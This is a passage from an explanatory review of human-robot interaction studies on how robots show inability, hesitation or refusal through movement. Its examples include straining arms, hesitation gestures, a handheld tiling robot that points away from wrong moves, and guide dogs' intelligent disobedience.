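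This evidence is limited. Ngo and colleagues left out the headshake, so they could not check whether people in the room with a robot also interpret that gesture as disobedience. With 24 people, each combination of failure and explanation occurred only six times. Everyone had also just watched the robot move two blocks and try to grasp a third, so they had little reason to doubt that it was willing.

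### Why the results differ

The two experiments disagree less than they first appear to. The movement that confused Han and Yanco's viewers, an arm repeatedly reaching for a cup, is close to the repeated failure that Kwon and colleagues used for comparison. It was uninformative in their experiment too, where viewers ranked the true cause no better than chance. Both experiments suggest that repeating a failed action does not show viewers why it failed. Only Kwon and colleagues tested a movement designed to make the cause clearer.

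Viewers may even mistake repeated reaching for indecision. Bector and colleagues built their hesitant arm movement from pauses and three slow retreats of 5 cm each, which broadly resembles a hand that draws back from an object and returns to it three times. They point out that an uncertain robot may be capable of the action. If viewers think a robot that cannot reach a cup is undecided, they will wait for it to decide.

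In one experiment, viewers could not see that a cup was heavy or a cabinet was locked, but they could see the robot's hand on the object and the rest of its body straining against it, so whatever was stopping the hand had to be at the object. In the other, Baxter's hand stopped in empty air. The obstacle was the gap between the hand and the cup, which is hard to judge in a video, and the arm could have stopped there for many reasons.

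The in-person experiment gives this some support. Participants found it significantly more unexpected when the robot grasped at a block that did not exist than when a block was too far away or too wide. They could see a block's distance and width, but not an error in the robot's perception.

Kwon and colleagues' method would not have helped much with the distant cup. When the hand has reached as far as it can, the arm is straight, so the elbow cannot move to imitate anything while the hand and shoulder stay in place. The base could roll forwards, but then the robot would be able to reach the cup. Their method also does not cover failures of grasping or perception, as they acknowledge.

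What the researchers asked people matters too. Kwon and colleagues checked whether people could identify the cause, while Han and Yanco asked whether the robot should explain itself, what it should explain, and why. Someone who had correctly guessed that the cup was out of reach might still say that the robot should explain, if only to confirm the guess. The difference between multiple-choice and open answers matters less, because Kwon and colleagues also asked people to describe the goal and the cause in their own words. Those who saw the optimised movement were significantly more likely to get each right.

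The most important difference for refusal is probably that somebody had given Baxter an instruction. Kwon and colleagues' participants had to guess what the robot was trying to do, so they did not know of any instruction it could be disobeying. Han and Yanco's viewers knew that the robot was supposed to hand over the cup, so disobedience was an obvious interpretation when it shook its head. A person who has just pushed a joystick or asked for a cup also knows what the robot is supposed to be doing, so the jump from 60% to 95% in recognising the goal would help her little. The change in the ranking of causes would help her more, but Kwon and colleagues measured it among people who had no reason to suspect a refusal.

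The experiments suggest that an arm straining against an object can help an observer identify a physical obstacle, at least when the observer watches a short video and chooses from a list of causes. Looking, reaching and headshaking don't explain an obstacle that the observer can't make out, and the observer may mistake a headshake for a refusal.

### When a headshake follows an effort

A headshake may be easier to understand after the robot has visibly tried. *ELEGNT* (Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot built at Apple that looks like a desk lamp, with a six-jointed arm and the lamp as its head. In one scene, a user tells it to move somewhere it cannot reach. A plain version moves towards the place, stops at its limit and reports the error aloud. An expressive version pauses first, stretches when it reaches its limit, looks back at the user, shakes its head and then speaks.

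Hu and colleagues showed videos of both versions, along with five other scenes, to 21 people from within the company. One said the expressive lamp in this scene had "a resilient spirit", which is very different from disobedience. But another thought the plain version "seemed to struggle", so the reach alone conveyed some effort. In this scene and the two other practical ones, the expressive movements did not significantly change how intelligent or engaging the robot seemed, or how willing people were to interact with it.

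The lamp also spoke in both versions, so it had little need to prevent the misunderstanding through movement. Hu and colleagues did not test whether anyone could tell from the movement why it had failed. The scene therefore shows a plausible order for the signals, with the effort before the headshake, but not that this order prevents the misunderstanding.

### Gestures that accompany a spoken refusal

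Unlike Baxter, the robot in *How to Tune your Draggin'* (Naughton and Williams, 2021) was refusing instructions. The study examined how the robot's gaze and gestures affected the tact of what it said. Participants watched videos of NAO, a small humanoid, during a game of Battleship. When one player leaves the room, the other asks the robot to cheat for him by adding pegs to the absent player's ships, or to look in that player's wallet for money.

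The robot objects by either asking "Are you sure you should be asking me to do that?" or rebuking the player, saying it is wrong. While speaking, it looks at the camera or away, and it shrugs or puts its hands on its hips. Each participant heard one request and one reply, and saw that reply with all four combinations of gaze and gesture. Naughton and Williams recruited 200 people but discarded 92, mostly because their written answers suggested that they were bots or had not watched properly, which left 108.

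People liked the robot about as much after seeing it shrug as they had before the videos (a gain of 0.2 on a 100-point scale), but its likeability fell by 8.3 points when it put its hands on its hips. They also rated the shrug as slightly more appropriate, at 88.2 compared with 83.4 for hands on hips. Gaze made no difference to either rating.

The shrug may have weakened the message a little. When the robot shrugged, people thought it considered the request more permissible (24.7 out of 100, compared with 21.8). Oddly, they also thought it considered the request more wrong (24.7, compared with 22.3). Participants' own ratings of how wrong the requests were averaged below 20, which is implausibly low for theft and cheating. If that scale was reversed, the shrug made the robot seem more lenient on both measures. Both differences are only two or three points.

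Participants liked the robot less when it asked the softer question than when it delivered the rebuke, and many described the question as "condescending" or "sassy". Naughton and Williams suspect that this was because the videos put participants in the place of the person making the request, whereas participants in earlier studies watched as bystanders. Someone whose wheelchair resists her is also the one making the request, so bystanders' ratings may be a poor guide to how she would take it.

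In all of these videos, the robot's words made the objection clear and the gesture only changed its manner. A silent robot would have to convey both the objection and its manner by gesture. People shrug when they decline and also when they don't know or cannot help, so a silent shrug might be better liked than hands on hips but harder to recognise as a refusal. Naughton and Williams did not test silent gestures, and a wheelchair or a single arm has no shoulders or hips, so it could not make either gesture.

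### Telling "cannot" from "will not"

A headshake can mean either inability or refusal, so an observer cannot tell which one the robot is showing. Straining is better evidence of inability, because a robot that had decided not to lift a cup would have no reason to strain at it. The optimised movement is therefore a promising way for a robot to show that it is not refusing, which may be as useful as a way to refuse.

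A refusing robot could do the reverse and show that it is able. An arm could lift the cup a centimetre and put it back down. A wheelchair that has stopped at a step could roll back a little and return, showing that its motors work. A chair caught on a door sill could instead push against it repeatedly without moving forward, to show that it is stuck. None of these experiments tested such a display, and people might misread it. Someone who sees a cup go up and down again may conclude that the robot lost its grip, and small movements back and forth can look like hesitation.

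Testing whether people mistake a robot's inability for refusal would require participants who had given the robot an instruction themselves and who could answer that it was refusing. They should also say what they think is happening before they see a list of answers, as Bector and colleagues' participants did when they described each arm movement. Otherwise the list might suggest refusal to people who wouldn't have thought of it, or rule it out for those who had.

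A designer could also misuse the straining movement. It takes about half a second to compute when the robot's base stays still, so a robot could produce it in the middle of a task, even one it was able to finish. Pretending to be unable, perhaps to refuse tactfully, would hide the fact that the robot had made a decision the person could contest. It could also be dangerous. After seeing both movements, Kwon and colleagues' participants wanted to help the straining robot more than the one that repeated its failure. If a robot judged a pan too hot to move and pretended that it could not lift it, the person beside it might well pick up the pan.

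## Hesitation when a person and a robot reach for the same thing

When two people reach for the last cup on a table, both hands usually slow down and one draws back, often without a word. Robotics researchers call this a resource conflict. A robot arm that draws back could take the cup but does not, and a refusing robot likewise has to show that it could act but is not doing so. But nobody has told the robot to take the cup. It is holding back from its own part of a shared task, so applying these experiments to refusal is again an inference.

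### Copying human hesitation

Moon, Parker and colleagues (2011), in *Did you see it hesitate?*, recorded people's arm movements as they reached for something and drew back, sometimes hesitating. They reproduced the movements on a robot arm with six joints. 86 people watched recordings of the humans and the robot, and scored whether each movement showed a hesitation. The scores indicated that people can recognise hesitation in a robot arm that has no face or voice. The researchers also used the scores to work out which features of the movement mattered.

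In her thesis, *What should a robot do?* (Moon, 2012), Moon turned those features into the Acceleration-based Hesitation Profile, which a robot can apply to a new reach. The profile specifies how the hand speeds up and slows down. In an ordinary reach, the hand accelerates away from the body and then brakes to a stop at the object. In a hesitation with a retreat, the hand brakes too early to reach the object, and the backward acceleration continues after the hand has stopped, so it starts to withdraw.

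In a hesitation the robot's hand stops and pulls back, while in an emergency stop it only stops. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hand moving at 0.6 metres per second brakes at 3 metres per second squared. It stops after 0.2 seconds and 6 cm. If the same backward acceleration lasts another 0.1 seconds, the hand is then retreating at 0.3 metres per second. In an emergency stop, a hand that brakes four times as hard stops within 1.5 cm and stays there. Both movements avoid the collision, but only the first looks like something a person would do on noticing another hand.

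Before extracting the profile, Moon had established through a pilot experiment and six online surveys that people see hesitation in robot movements that mimic human ones. She then tested the profile in two studies, one to validate it and one in which people shared a task with the robot. People perceived hesitation both when they watched the robot and when they worked with it. But the hesitation did not significantly change their opinion of the robot or the team's performance compared with the abrupt stop typical of industrial robots.

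So people could recognise the signal without benefiting from it, probably because it didn't change what they should do next. Whether the arm hesitates or halts, the person can see that it is no longer coming, so she takes the object.

### Giving the person a chance to reply

The signal matters more if the robot might still take the cup. Suppose a robot stops whenever someone's hand comes close and waits until the hand has gone. If the person politely stops too, both wait. If the robot instead always starts moving again after two seconds, it may do so just as the person does.

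When two people reach for the same thing, they settle who goes first by watching each other. One hand edges forward, and the other either retreats or doesn't. Moon (2017), in *Negotiating with robots*, built the Negotiative Hesitation Generator, a program that gives a robot arm the same ability. It creates the arm's trajectory in real time and reacts to what the person does, so either the person or the robot may yield. Moon based it on the hesitations people use with each other in this situation.

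To test it, Moon designed tasks in which the person and the robot would often need the same resource at the same moment, so that conflicts arose spontaneously as they worked. *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts* (Moon, Hashmi and Van der Loos, 2021) describes an experiment that compared the generator with a robot that simply stopped. According to the thesis, negotiation could resolve conflicts faster and significantly improve the outcome of the task without endangering the user.

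The faster resolution is weak evidence that people understood the gesture, since a robot that always gave way would also end conflicts quickly. The better outcome is stronger evidence, because such a robot would keep falling behind with its own share of the work. The contrast with the 2012 result also suggests that responding to the person matters more than the shape of the movement. A hesitation that imitated a human's did no better than an abrupt stop, but one that responded to the person's next move did better.

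Another program from the same period lets a person change the robot's choice after the arm has started to move. In *Timely Negotiation and Correction of Shared Intentions With Body Motion* (2019), a robot arm picks up an object and hands it to someone's left or right hand. If she holds out one hand, the robot takes that as her preference. If she holds out both, the robot takes that as an offer to choose and should do so quickly. If she holds out neither, she has expressed no preference. Most robot programs switch instantly between actions, but this one switches gradually, so the arm can waver between the two hands, reconsider partway or abandon the reach if she walks away. The handover showed that the method was feasible but did not measure how well people understood it.

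Both programs let people contest what a robot is doing by continuing the movement they are already making. A person who wants the cup keeps reaching. This would also be a natural way to object to a refusal, since someone whose wheelchair resists her will probably keep pushing the joystick.

But persistence is a poor way to decide who should win when the robot has detected a danger. In a dispute over a cup, whichever of the two is more persistent probably needs it more, and little is lost if the wrong one gets it. A user at the top of a step, however, may be insisting because she has not seen the step.

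### Backing off at a doorway

Wheeled robots can make a version of the same gesture. If a robot and a pedestrian reach a doorway together, the robot can stop and roll back a little to show that the pedestrian may go first. In *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots*, Reinhardt and Bengler (2021) trace this "back-off" to the human-inspired hesitations that earlier researchers had programmed into industrial robots. In Reinhardt's previous experiment, a robot reversed at up to 0.2 metres per second for either one second (19 cm) or three seconds (54 cm).

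A longer backward movement is easier to see but takes more time and needs more room behind the robot. To find the minimum length, Reinhardt and Bengler put 50 people in a virtual corridor with a door. After a training phase in which a robot backed off to let them through, participants set the speed they preferred and the shortest distance that would still make it clear that the robot was yielding. The robots ranged from 15 cm to just over a metre in height, and participants saw them from the front or from the side.

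People wanted larger robots to back off further. Viewpoint had only weak effects, even though a robot reversing directly away from someone mostly seems to shrink. An exploratory analysis suggested that it may also be useful to design for the duration of the movement.

These participants already knew that the robot was giving way and were deciding how plainly it should do so. The results can therefore guide how big the gesture should be, but they don't show whether a stranger would understand it. They also don't carry over directly to a wheelchair, because its user feels the movement from the seat instead of seeing it from across a corridor. She might mistake an uncommanded roll backwards for a fault.

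A robot can also use motion to signal a person to give way. In *I Get It Already!*, Knight, Lee and colleagues had a robotic chair try to squeeze past people who were doing a puzzle at a standing desk. The chair approached each participant three times, using a different gesture each time. Participants moved out of its way in slightly less than half the trials. People may not respond to a robot simply because they are busy, as these participants were, so the robot needs a way to act when it gets no response.

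### When a stopped robot is not giving way

Outside the laboratory, people often have to interpret a robot that stops without gesturing. For *Walking with Robots* (2026), Brown, Pelikan and Broth filmed two models of cleaning robot for six hours in a large European airport. In one scene, a couple and a mother with her child are crossing a hall as a robot approaches from the side. The robot could have passed before they arrived, but it halts directly in front of them. They stop too, and nobody moves for a few seconds.

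Then the pedestrians decide to walk around it, the couple on one side and the mother and child on the other. The robot starts moving again almost immediately, into the path of the mother and child. The mother pulls the child along, nearly running, to get past in time, and the robot turns slightly towards them as they go. The pedestrians had no way to tell whether the robot had stopped to let them pass or was stuck, and it turned out not to be yielding.

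Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem, a term from earlier research on self-driving cars. Those cars sometimes appeared to be waiting for another car, then moved off just as it did. The robots and pedestrians may set off together because the robots brake when something is in their way and resume when the way is clear, so people who step aside to go around a robot also trigger it to start. This is a guess, since Brown and colleagues did not examine the robots' software.

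In another scene, a robot heads for the gap between the first and second people in a café queue. They move apart to let it through. The robot stops and wiggles, and the second person widens the gap further. The robot stays where it is, turns its steering wheel fully right and then fully left, and drives around the end of the queue, where a third person has to get out of its way.

The wiggling looks like a hesitation, and the people in the queue responded to it as one, making the robot an offer and then improving it. But the robot's movement did not depend on their response. This is the biggest difference between the airport robots and Moon's arm, and it matters because a hesitation is useful to the other person only if her response affects what happens next.

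The video shows how these misunderstandings unfold but not how common they are, because Brown and colleagues chose clips in which something went wrong, went notably well, or seemed unusual or typical. They say the robots moved without trouble much of the time. The delays were short, and people mostly walked around the robots and carried on. The same uncertainty would matter more to somebody sitting in the machine, who could not walk around it.

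A back-off might have helped in the hall, because it would have cleared the path as well as shown that the robot was giving way. The robot would then have had to stay back until everyone had passed. If it had reversed and then set off again as people moved, it would have misled them more than the plain stop did. A robot hemmed in by a crowd, like the one Brown and colleagues filmed among passengers leaving a plane, may have no room to reverse.

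Another remedy is to show which way the robot will go next. *Unclogging Our Arteries* (2019) describes an experiment in which people met a robot on a conflicting path, and the robot signalled its direction with either a light or the gaze of a face. Their paths still conflicted in all 11 encounters with the light and in 8 of the 16 with the gaze. The researchers had excluded 11 of the original 38 participants, eight of them because of a software failure. Even with the 27 who remained, the difference is hard to attribute to chance.

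### Giving way or in doubt

When a person and a robot reach for the same object, the person can see why the robot hesitates, so the robot does not have to convey a reason. If no one else is reaching, the same movement suggests that something is wrong with the robot's understanding of the task.

Bector and colleagues designed their hesitant arm movement, mentioned in the previous sections, to show this sort of doubt. They describe an arm's progress by how fast it closes the distance to its target:

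ρ = −d‖g‖/dt

Here ‖g‖ is the distance from the hand to the target, and ρ is positive when the hand approaches, zero when it pauses and negative when it retreats. In a confident movement ρ never falls below zero, while in a hesitant one it changes sign repeatedly, with pauses in between. Their theory also includes complete stillness, the state of a robot that has given up on the task, but they left it out of the experiment because nothing about a motionless arm distinguishes this state.

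Fifty-five people watched an animated arm approach an object with four different movements, one of them hesitant, while nobody else reached for it. Before they saw a list of labels, they most often called the hesitant movement "confused". When they chose from the list, 34 called it hesitant and 14 called it fearful. The true recognition rate is probably lower than 34 in 55, because participants saw all four movements together and could match some to the labels by elimination.

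People teaching a robot may also treat its pauses as a sign of its character. In *Impact of nonverbal robot behaviour on human teachers' perceptions*, an online experiment with 167 people, a trainee robot's gaze, arm speed and pauses affected how confident and how eager to learn it seemed. A teacher who sees a pause as a lack of confidence is likely to encourage the robot or repeat the lesson, which would be the wrong response if the robot had paused because the act was dangerous.

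In *Dance2Hesitate*, Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues (2026) note that a pause that looks like deference in one setting may look like a malfunction in another, so they kept the setting fixed. Eleven dancers guided a robot arm by hand towards a tower of wooden blocks with slight, significant or extreme hesitancy, producing 66 movements. Engineers could use these movements to train a robot with adjustable hesitancy. The labels record the hesitancy the dancers meant to express, so someone would still have to check whether onlookers can tell the levels apart.

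However, a finer scale would still not show why the robot is hesitating. A robot that is extremely hesitant about a tower of blocks may be unsure where the tower is, or it may have detected a risk of knocking it over or a child's hand behind it. Hesitating can also take too long. Bector and colleagues' hesitant arm paused five times for 1.67 seconds each, more than eight seconds in all, which is too long for a wheelchair approaching a step.

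Their comparisons, which varied one feature at a time, do suggest how a robot might refuse without seeming doubtful. Of the 55 participants, 54 thought an arm that retreated five times was more hesitant than one that retreated once. Longer pauses and longer retreats also made it seem more hesitant. A refusing robot should therefore probably withdraw once, without lingering, and stay back. The reach-and-withdraw movements in *HazardArena* already roughly follow this pattern. An abrupt withdrawal could look like fear, though, since 38 people chose "fearful" for a movement that combined a sudden retreat with pauses and a slight shiver.

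Wavering makes a robot seem unsure, but it also shows a person that she can still influence the decision. If the robot instead withdraws once and stays back, it looks as if it has decided, and she may not realise that she can still object.

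## A handheld robot that declines a wrong move

A robot arm that pulls back shows that it is holding off, but not what the person should do instead. Engineers at the University of Bristol have built a handheld robot that points to show the person what to do. It has a motorised tip, and the user carries it like a long power drill. *The design and evaluation of a cooperative handheld robot* (Gregg-Smith and Mayol-Cuevas, 2015) describes the first version, which had a flexible, cable-driven trunk. The user brings the tip to the right area and steers it round obstacles, while the robot positions it precisely and keeps track of the job.

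The robot had narrow but accurate information about its task. Mayol-Cuevas told The Engineer (*Bristol team develop intelligent handheld robots*) that the team programmed each task by hand and used external cameras to track markers on the robot and the objects. A tool on a building site would have much less information about its surroundings.

### Refusing a black tile

In one task, the user fills in a pattern with red and black tiles, in any order she likes. She brings the robot's tip to a stack, where the robot picks up a tile, then carries it to the board, where the robot sets the tile down. If she goes back for a black tile when the pattern needs no more, the robot does not pick one up and points its tip at the red stack instead (Mayol-Cuevas, 2022, *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research*).

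This is an actual refusal, which is rare in research on wordless robots. The arms that strained or hesitated were not refusing an instruction. Here, the user asks for a tile by bringing the tip to a stack, so bringing it to the black stack is an instruction. The robot detects this instruction and is able to carry it out, since it has picked up black tiles until then, but its program forbids it.

Pointing also makes the refusal harder to mistake for a fault. A headshake could mean either that the robot can't take the tile or that it won't, but losing its grip would not make the tool turn towards the red stack. Pointing there shows the user that the robot will not take this tile but would take one from that stack.

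The gesture does not show the user why the robot declined the move. It would be the same if the black stack were empty or if the red tiles had to go down first. Usually she can work out the reason by looking at the pattern. But if a black tile has slipped off the board and the robot is still counting it, she is right to want another, and the robot points at the red stack just as confidently.

The user may also miss the refusal, because the robot points when it is not refusing too. *Bristol Researchers Create Handheld 3D Printed Robots That Assist & Correct Users*, an article on 3DPrint.com, reproduces the 2015 paper's captioned pictures of the task, in which the robot points towards a valid place for the tile it is holding and refuses to drop it anywhere incorrect. If the user does not notice that the tip has declined a black tile, she will take the robot's pointing at the red stack as the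 next step and fetch the right tile without learning that she had made a mistake.

Pointing has two other limits. The tip can point at only one place at a time, so it cannot show that any of five empty spaces would do. And sometimes there is no alternative to point at. Mayol-Cuevas imagines a smart drill that uses floor plans to locate a pipe behind the wall and stops the user from drilling into it. The drill could swing its bit to a safer spot, but the user wants a hole where she was drilling, and she can't see the pipe.

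### How well people follow a pointing tool

Gregg-Smith and Mayol-Cuevas tested the 2015 robot on tiling and on aiming at points in space, as if painting. They compared three levels of autonomy: a tool that did nothing by itself, one that advised the user, and one that also acted, including by correcting or refusing wrong moves. According to Bristol Health Partners' *Researchers develop intelligent handheld robots* (2015), users tended to prefer the most autonomous version, and there was evidence that it shortened completion times and reduced perceived workload. Mayol-Cuevas told The Engineer that it saved time in only some of the tasks.

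These results do not show that people liked being refused, because the version that refused also did the most work for them. They may have put up with the refusals to get the help.

*Investigating Spatial Guidance For a Cooperative Handheld Robot* (Gregg-Smith and Mayol-Cuevas, 2016) tested the pointing more precisely. By then the robot had a more mobile tip, was 1.19 metres long and weighed 3.5 kg. To choose where to point, the program finds the shortest clear route between the target and the robot. It then moves the tip as far along that route as it can reach, facing the way the user should go. Close to the target, the tip matches the required position and angle.

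Twenty-one people used the robot to reach random points around a small table. They had to get within 5 mm and 5° of each target and stay there for a fifth of a second. They did this with pointing alone and with each of three displays that showed the target: a handheld screen, a see-through augmented-reality display and a virtual-reality headset. They also used each display with a plain wand instead of the robot. In each of the seven conditions, everyone practised on ten targets and then completed ten recorded trials.

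| Compared with | Time with pointing alone | Workload with pointing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and handheld screen | Slower | No significant difference |
| Robot and see-through display | Slower | No significant difference |
| Robot and virtual-reality headset | Slower | Higher |
| Wand and handheld screen | Faster | Lower |
| Wand and see-through display | Faster | No significant difference |
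| Wand and virtual-reality headset | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The robot pointed in all four conditions, so the first three rows show what a screen adds to pointing. Mayol-Cuevas later wrote that gestures can rival screens. That is fair for workload, but people were significantly faster with every screen than with pointing alone.

When Gregg-Smith and Mayol-Cuevas reanalysed the recordings with looser accuracy requirements, times fell considerably with the wand but hardly changed with the robot. People apparently needed the gesture only to bring the tool near the target, and the robot handled the last few millimetres. A user who has to find the red stack needs even less precision.

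The participants could therefore follow a pointing robot without a screen. But they pressed a button to ask for each target and had no plans of their own, so nothing in the experiment resembled a refusal. When the robot refuses a move, someone already reaching for a black tile has to notice the gesture and then change her mind.

### When the user has her own plan

The 2015 robot sometimes chose one valid goal just as the user headed for another. One user complained that "The tool won't go where I want it to." Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas (2018), in *I Can See Your Aim*, blame one-way communication, since the robot showed its aim without observing the user's. A robot in that position is not refusing, because it has no information about what the user wants.

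They therefore fitted the tool with an eye tracker and tested it in a video game in which players carried the robot to stop falling targets with a virtual laser. One version followed its own plan and ignored the player. The other helped with whichever target the player was looking at. Both outperformed manual control, and in the faster games players rated the version that followed their gaze as more cooperative.

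Gaze at a single moment says little about what someone will do next. Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas (2019), in *Rebellion and Obedience*, set out to predict it. Sixteen people used the robot, with its tip held still, to copy a pattern of blocks on a television screen, which gave 912 examples of picking up a block and putting it down. For each block, the program turned the user's gaze into a score:

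P = exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²), with σ = 60 mm

Here d is the distance on the screen between the block and the point where the user is looking. A direct look scores 1, a look 60 mm away scores 0.61, and one 120 mm away scores 0.14. The program recorded these scores 75 times a second for four seconds, and a trained classifier used them to estimate how likely the user was to choose that block. To predict which block the user would pick up, the program also used glances at the places where the block would fit, because people tend to look at both the block and its destination before they move.

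Just before the user acted, the program correctly predicted the block 87.9% of the time and the destination 93.3% of the time. Random guessing would have been right at most 25% of the time. Accuracy for the block fell to 72.4% half a second ahead and 58.1% one second ahead. Destinations were easier to predict, with accuracy of 80.1% at 1.5 seconds ahead and 64.0% at three seconds.

### Rebelling on purpose

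These figures came from a robot that kept its tip still. When the tip moves, a user may go along with it, so nobody can tell whether the prediction was right. To test the predictions with a moving tip, Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas had the robot go against them. They reasoned that if this annoyed people more than following the predictions did, the predictions must mostly have been correct.

Twenty new people did the task three times, with the robot in a different mode each time. The researchers told them only that the robot would move and try to help. Its tip stayed retracted until one target seemed likely enough or, according to an earlier version of Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas's paper, until 1.3 seconds had passed. The tip then moved towards the most likely target ("follow intention"), the least likely one ("rebel") or a random one. Every target was valid, so the robot never steered anyone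 into a mistake.

After each round, participants rated their frustration as part of a standard workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. The eye tracker malfunctioned for two people, which left 18. Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas plotted the ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 without stating the averages:

| Modes compared | Difference in average frustration | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel and follow intention | Higher with rebel | 0.019 |
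| Random and follow intention | Not significant | 0.469 |
| Rebel and random | Not significant | 0.495 |

Participants made more corrective movements when the robot rebelled, but overall workload and the number of blocks placed per minute did not differ significantly between modes. Timing the work would therefore not have revealed a problem.

The experiment offers no evidence that deliberate opposition is more frustrating than indifference, but it was unlikely to detect a difference because the random and rebel modes behaved so similarly. When a block has four to six valid places, a random choice matches the user's only 17% to 25% of the time and otherwise goes against it, much as the rebel mode does. When a block had only one valid place left, the robot could not rebel.

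People's reactions to the rebel mode varied. "Now the robot does its own thing, I don't like it," one participant commented. Another found it easier "because I did not have to think much", and some began to follow the robot's lead. This second reaction is more worrying for anyone designing a refusal, because a user who has stopped thinking about the task won't object when the robot is wrong, while a frustrated user at least knows that the robot isn't doing what she wants.

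### Why the tiling refusal is a different case

Participants could not see why the robot resisted them, since the only reason was that the experimenters had programmed it to rebel. The study compared resistance with help, not unexplained resistance with explained resistance, so it does not show whether the lack of a visible reason caused their frustration. People might have been just as frustrated if they had known why the tip kept swinging away.

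The tiling robot was also correcting a mistake. A user who looks at the pattern can confirm that it has no room for another black tile, and may be glad of the correction. The rebel robot, however, overrode good choices. The user instructed it by carrying the tool towards one block, and the robot moved the tip towards another. Her gaze was not itself an instruction, because she was not looking at the block in order to direct the robot.

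A direct comparison would need a single task in which the robot sometimes declined a wrong move and sometimes a good one, with the reason visible in half of the cases of each kind. Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas conclude that a robot should follow the user's intention when the options are about equally important, and that is the safest lesson until someone runs such a study. Following it would also make the robot's refusals more informative, because a user who knows that the robot resists only when something is wrong has grounds to stop and check.

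### How the user could object

A person holding the robot has more power over it than someone sitting in a robotic wheelchair has over the chair, because the handheld robot cannot go anywhere by itself. It can decline to pick up a black tile, but it cannot fetch a red one unless the user carries it there. A user who disagrees can take the robot elsewhere, insist, or put it down.

She can ignore the suggestion by taking the robot elsewhere, but that does not get her a black tile. She can get one by putting the robot down and placing the tile by hand. Either way, she works around the refusal without contesting it. With the drill, this could be dangerous, since she could pick up an ordinary one and drill through the pipe.

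She would contest the refusal only by insisting, perhaps by holding the tip over the black stack, and Mayol-Cuevas describes no way for the tiling robot to respond to that. In the rebel mode, insisting with her eyes would have been counterproductive, because the longer she looked at the block she wanted, the more evidence the program would have had that it was the one to avoid.

A designer could easily let the user overrule the robot by insisting. The robot might comply if the user held the tip over the black stack for another two seconds, since an extra tile does little harm. The same rule would be as dangerous in a drill as in a wheelchair at the top of a step.

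The eye tracker could let the user correct the robot's reasons as well as overrule it. If she kept glancing at the gap where a tile had fallen off, the robot could check that space and revise its count. But it would often miss the glance. By the formula Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas fitted in 2018, the tracker has about a 65% chance of detecting her gaze when she looks 27° away from the tool's tip, and only about 16% at 40°, so she would have to hold the tool close to the gap while she looked at it.

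## Guide dogs and robot guides that refuse to go forward

Users of the handheld robot can see why it refused by looking at the tile pattern, but a blind person whose guide dog will not step off a kerb has to find the reason some other way, perhaps within seconds. Guide-dog schools have been teaching dogs to refuse, and people how to respond, for nearly a century.

Pemberton (2019), in *Cocreating guide dog partnerships*, credits the term "intelligent disobedience" to The Seeing Eye, an American school founded in 1929. The school's head trainer taught instructors to say "forward" in a gentle tone, so that the dog would take the word as a request to follow if doing so was safe. A leading German trainer of police and military dogs, by contrast, demanded unconditional obedience.

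### What the dog does and what the handler feels

The handler knows the route and decides when to turn or cross, while the dog gets them both past obstacles. At a kerb, the handler listens to the traffic and says "forward". According to Guiding Eyes for the Blind's *Guide Work Basics & Troubleshooting*, the dog should always move first, so it can refuse before the handler is in the road.

If a car is coming, a guide dog told to cross stays where it is. If a car appears when the dog and handler are halfway across, the dog may stop suddenly or take a few steps back, according to Pilot Dogs' *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023). Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* on barricades and traffic adds that some dogs speed up to get past the car, and treats that as equally correct. Dogs also refuse to board a bus across a wide gap (Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience*,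 2025) or to step off an empty subway platform (The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs*).

The handler feels this through a rigid handle fixed to the dog's harness. *System Configuration and Navigation of a Guide Dog Robot* (Hwang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the dog's pull was mostly below 40 newtons, about the weight of a 4 kg bag. When the dog stops, the pull disappears, and if the handler keeps walking, the handle presses back against her hand. She walks beside the dog's hindquarters, so her foot can reach the kerb in one step.

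A leash transmits much less than a rigid handle. In *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People* (2025), 16 of 18 participants preferred a rigid handle for a robot guide. When the leash was slack, they were slower to notice what the robot was doing.

Even through a good handle, the handler learns only that the dog is resisting and roughly where the danger is. Hwang, Jung and colleagues interviewed 23 handlers and five trainers for *Towards Robotic Companions* (2024), and one handler said of the dogs, "They can't communicate why, but they just stop." The stop may not mean danger. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Managing Your Guide Dog* lists sudden stopping as a sign that a dog is distracted.

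### How the handler looks for the reason

Pilot Dogs' *Navigating Obstacles* (2023) teaches a routine for when the dog stops and the handler doesn't know why:

1. Feel ahead with the right foot for a kerb or a change in level.
2. Sweep the right arm from side to side, then up and over the head.
3. If there is nothing there, say "Let's go", which here tells the dog to move nearer to whatever made it stop.
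4. On finding the obstacle, praise the dog and direct it around.

The third step lets the handler question the refusal without overruling it. The dog leads her close enough to touch the obstacle, which is probably as near as a guide can come to giving a reason without words.

This works for a barrier but not for a car, which may be gone before she can check and which she should not approach anyway. The schools tell handlers that after a dog reacts to traffic, they should stay calm, keep facing the same way and praise the dog, so a handler often has to reward a refusal without knowing whether it was right.

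If the handler searches and finds nothing, the chance that there is still a hazard depends on the dog's record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 18 of an experienced dog's last 20 unexplained stops were for hazards and two were for distractions, and that her searches find four out of five hazards. She would then find nothing after an average of 3.6 of the hazard stops and both of the distractions, so the chance of a hazard after an empty search is still 64%. For a new dog that stops for distractions half the time, it is 17%, which is still far too high to risk going forward at the edge of a platform. The two dogs' stops feel identical, so the difference comes entirely from what she knows about each dog.

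Some handlers whom Hwang and colleagues interviewed had gone ahead after finding no reason for the dog's stop. The accidents they mentioned included tripping off a kerb and falling into a pool. A trainer described a former client who died in a subway station after telling her dog to board a train that wasn't there. She had heard a train and was sure it was hers. It is unclear from the trainer's account whether the dog resisted, but it had no way to correct her mistaken belief.

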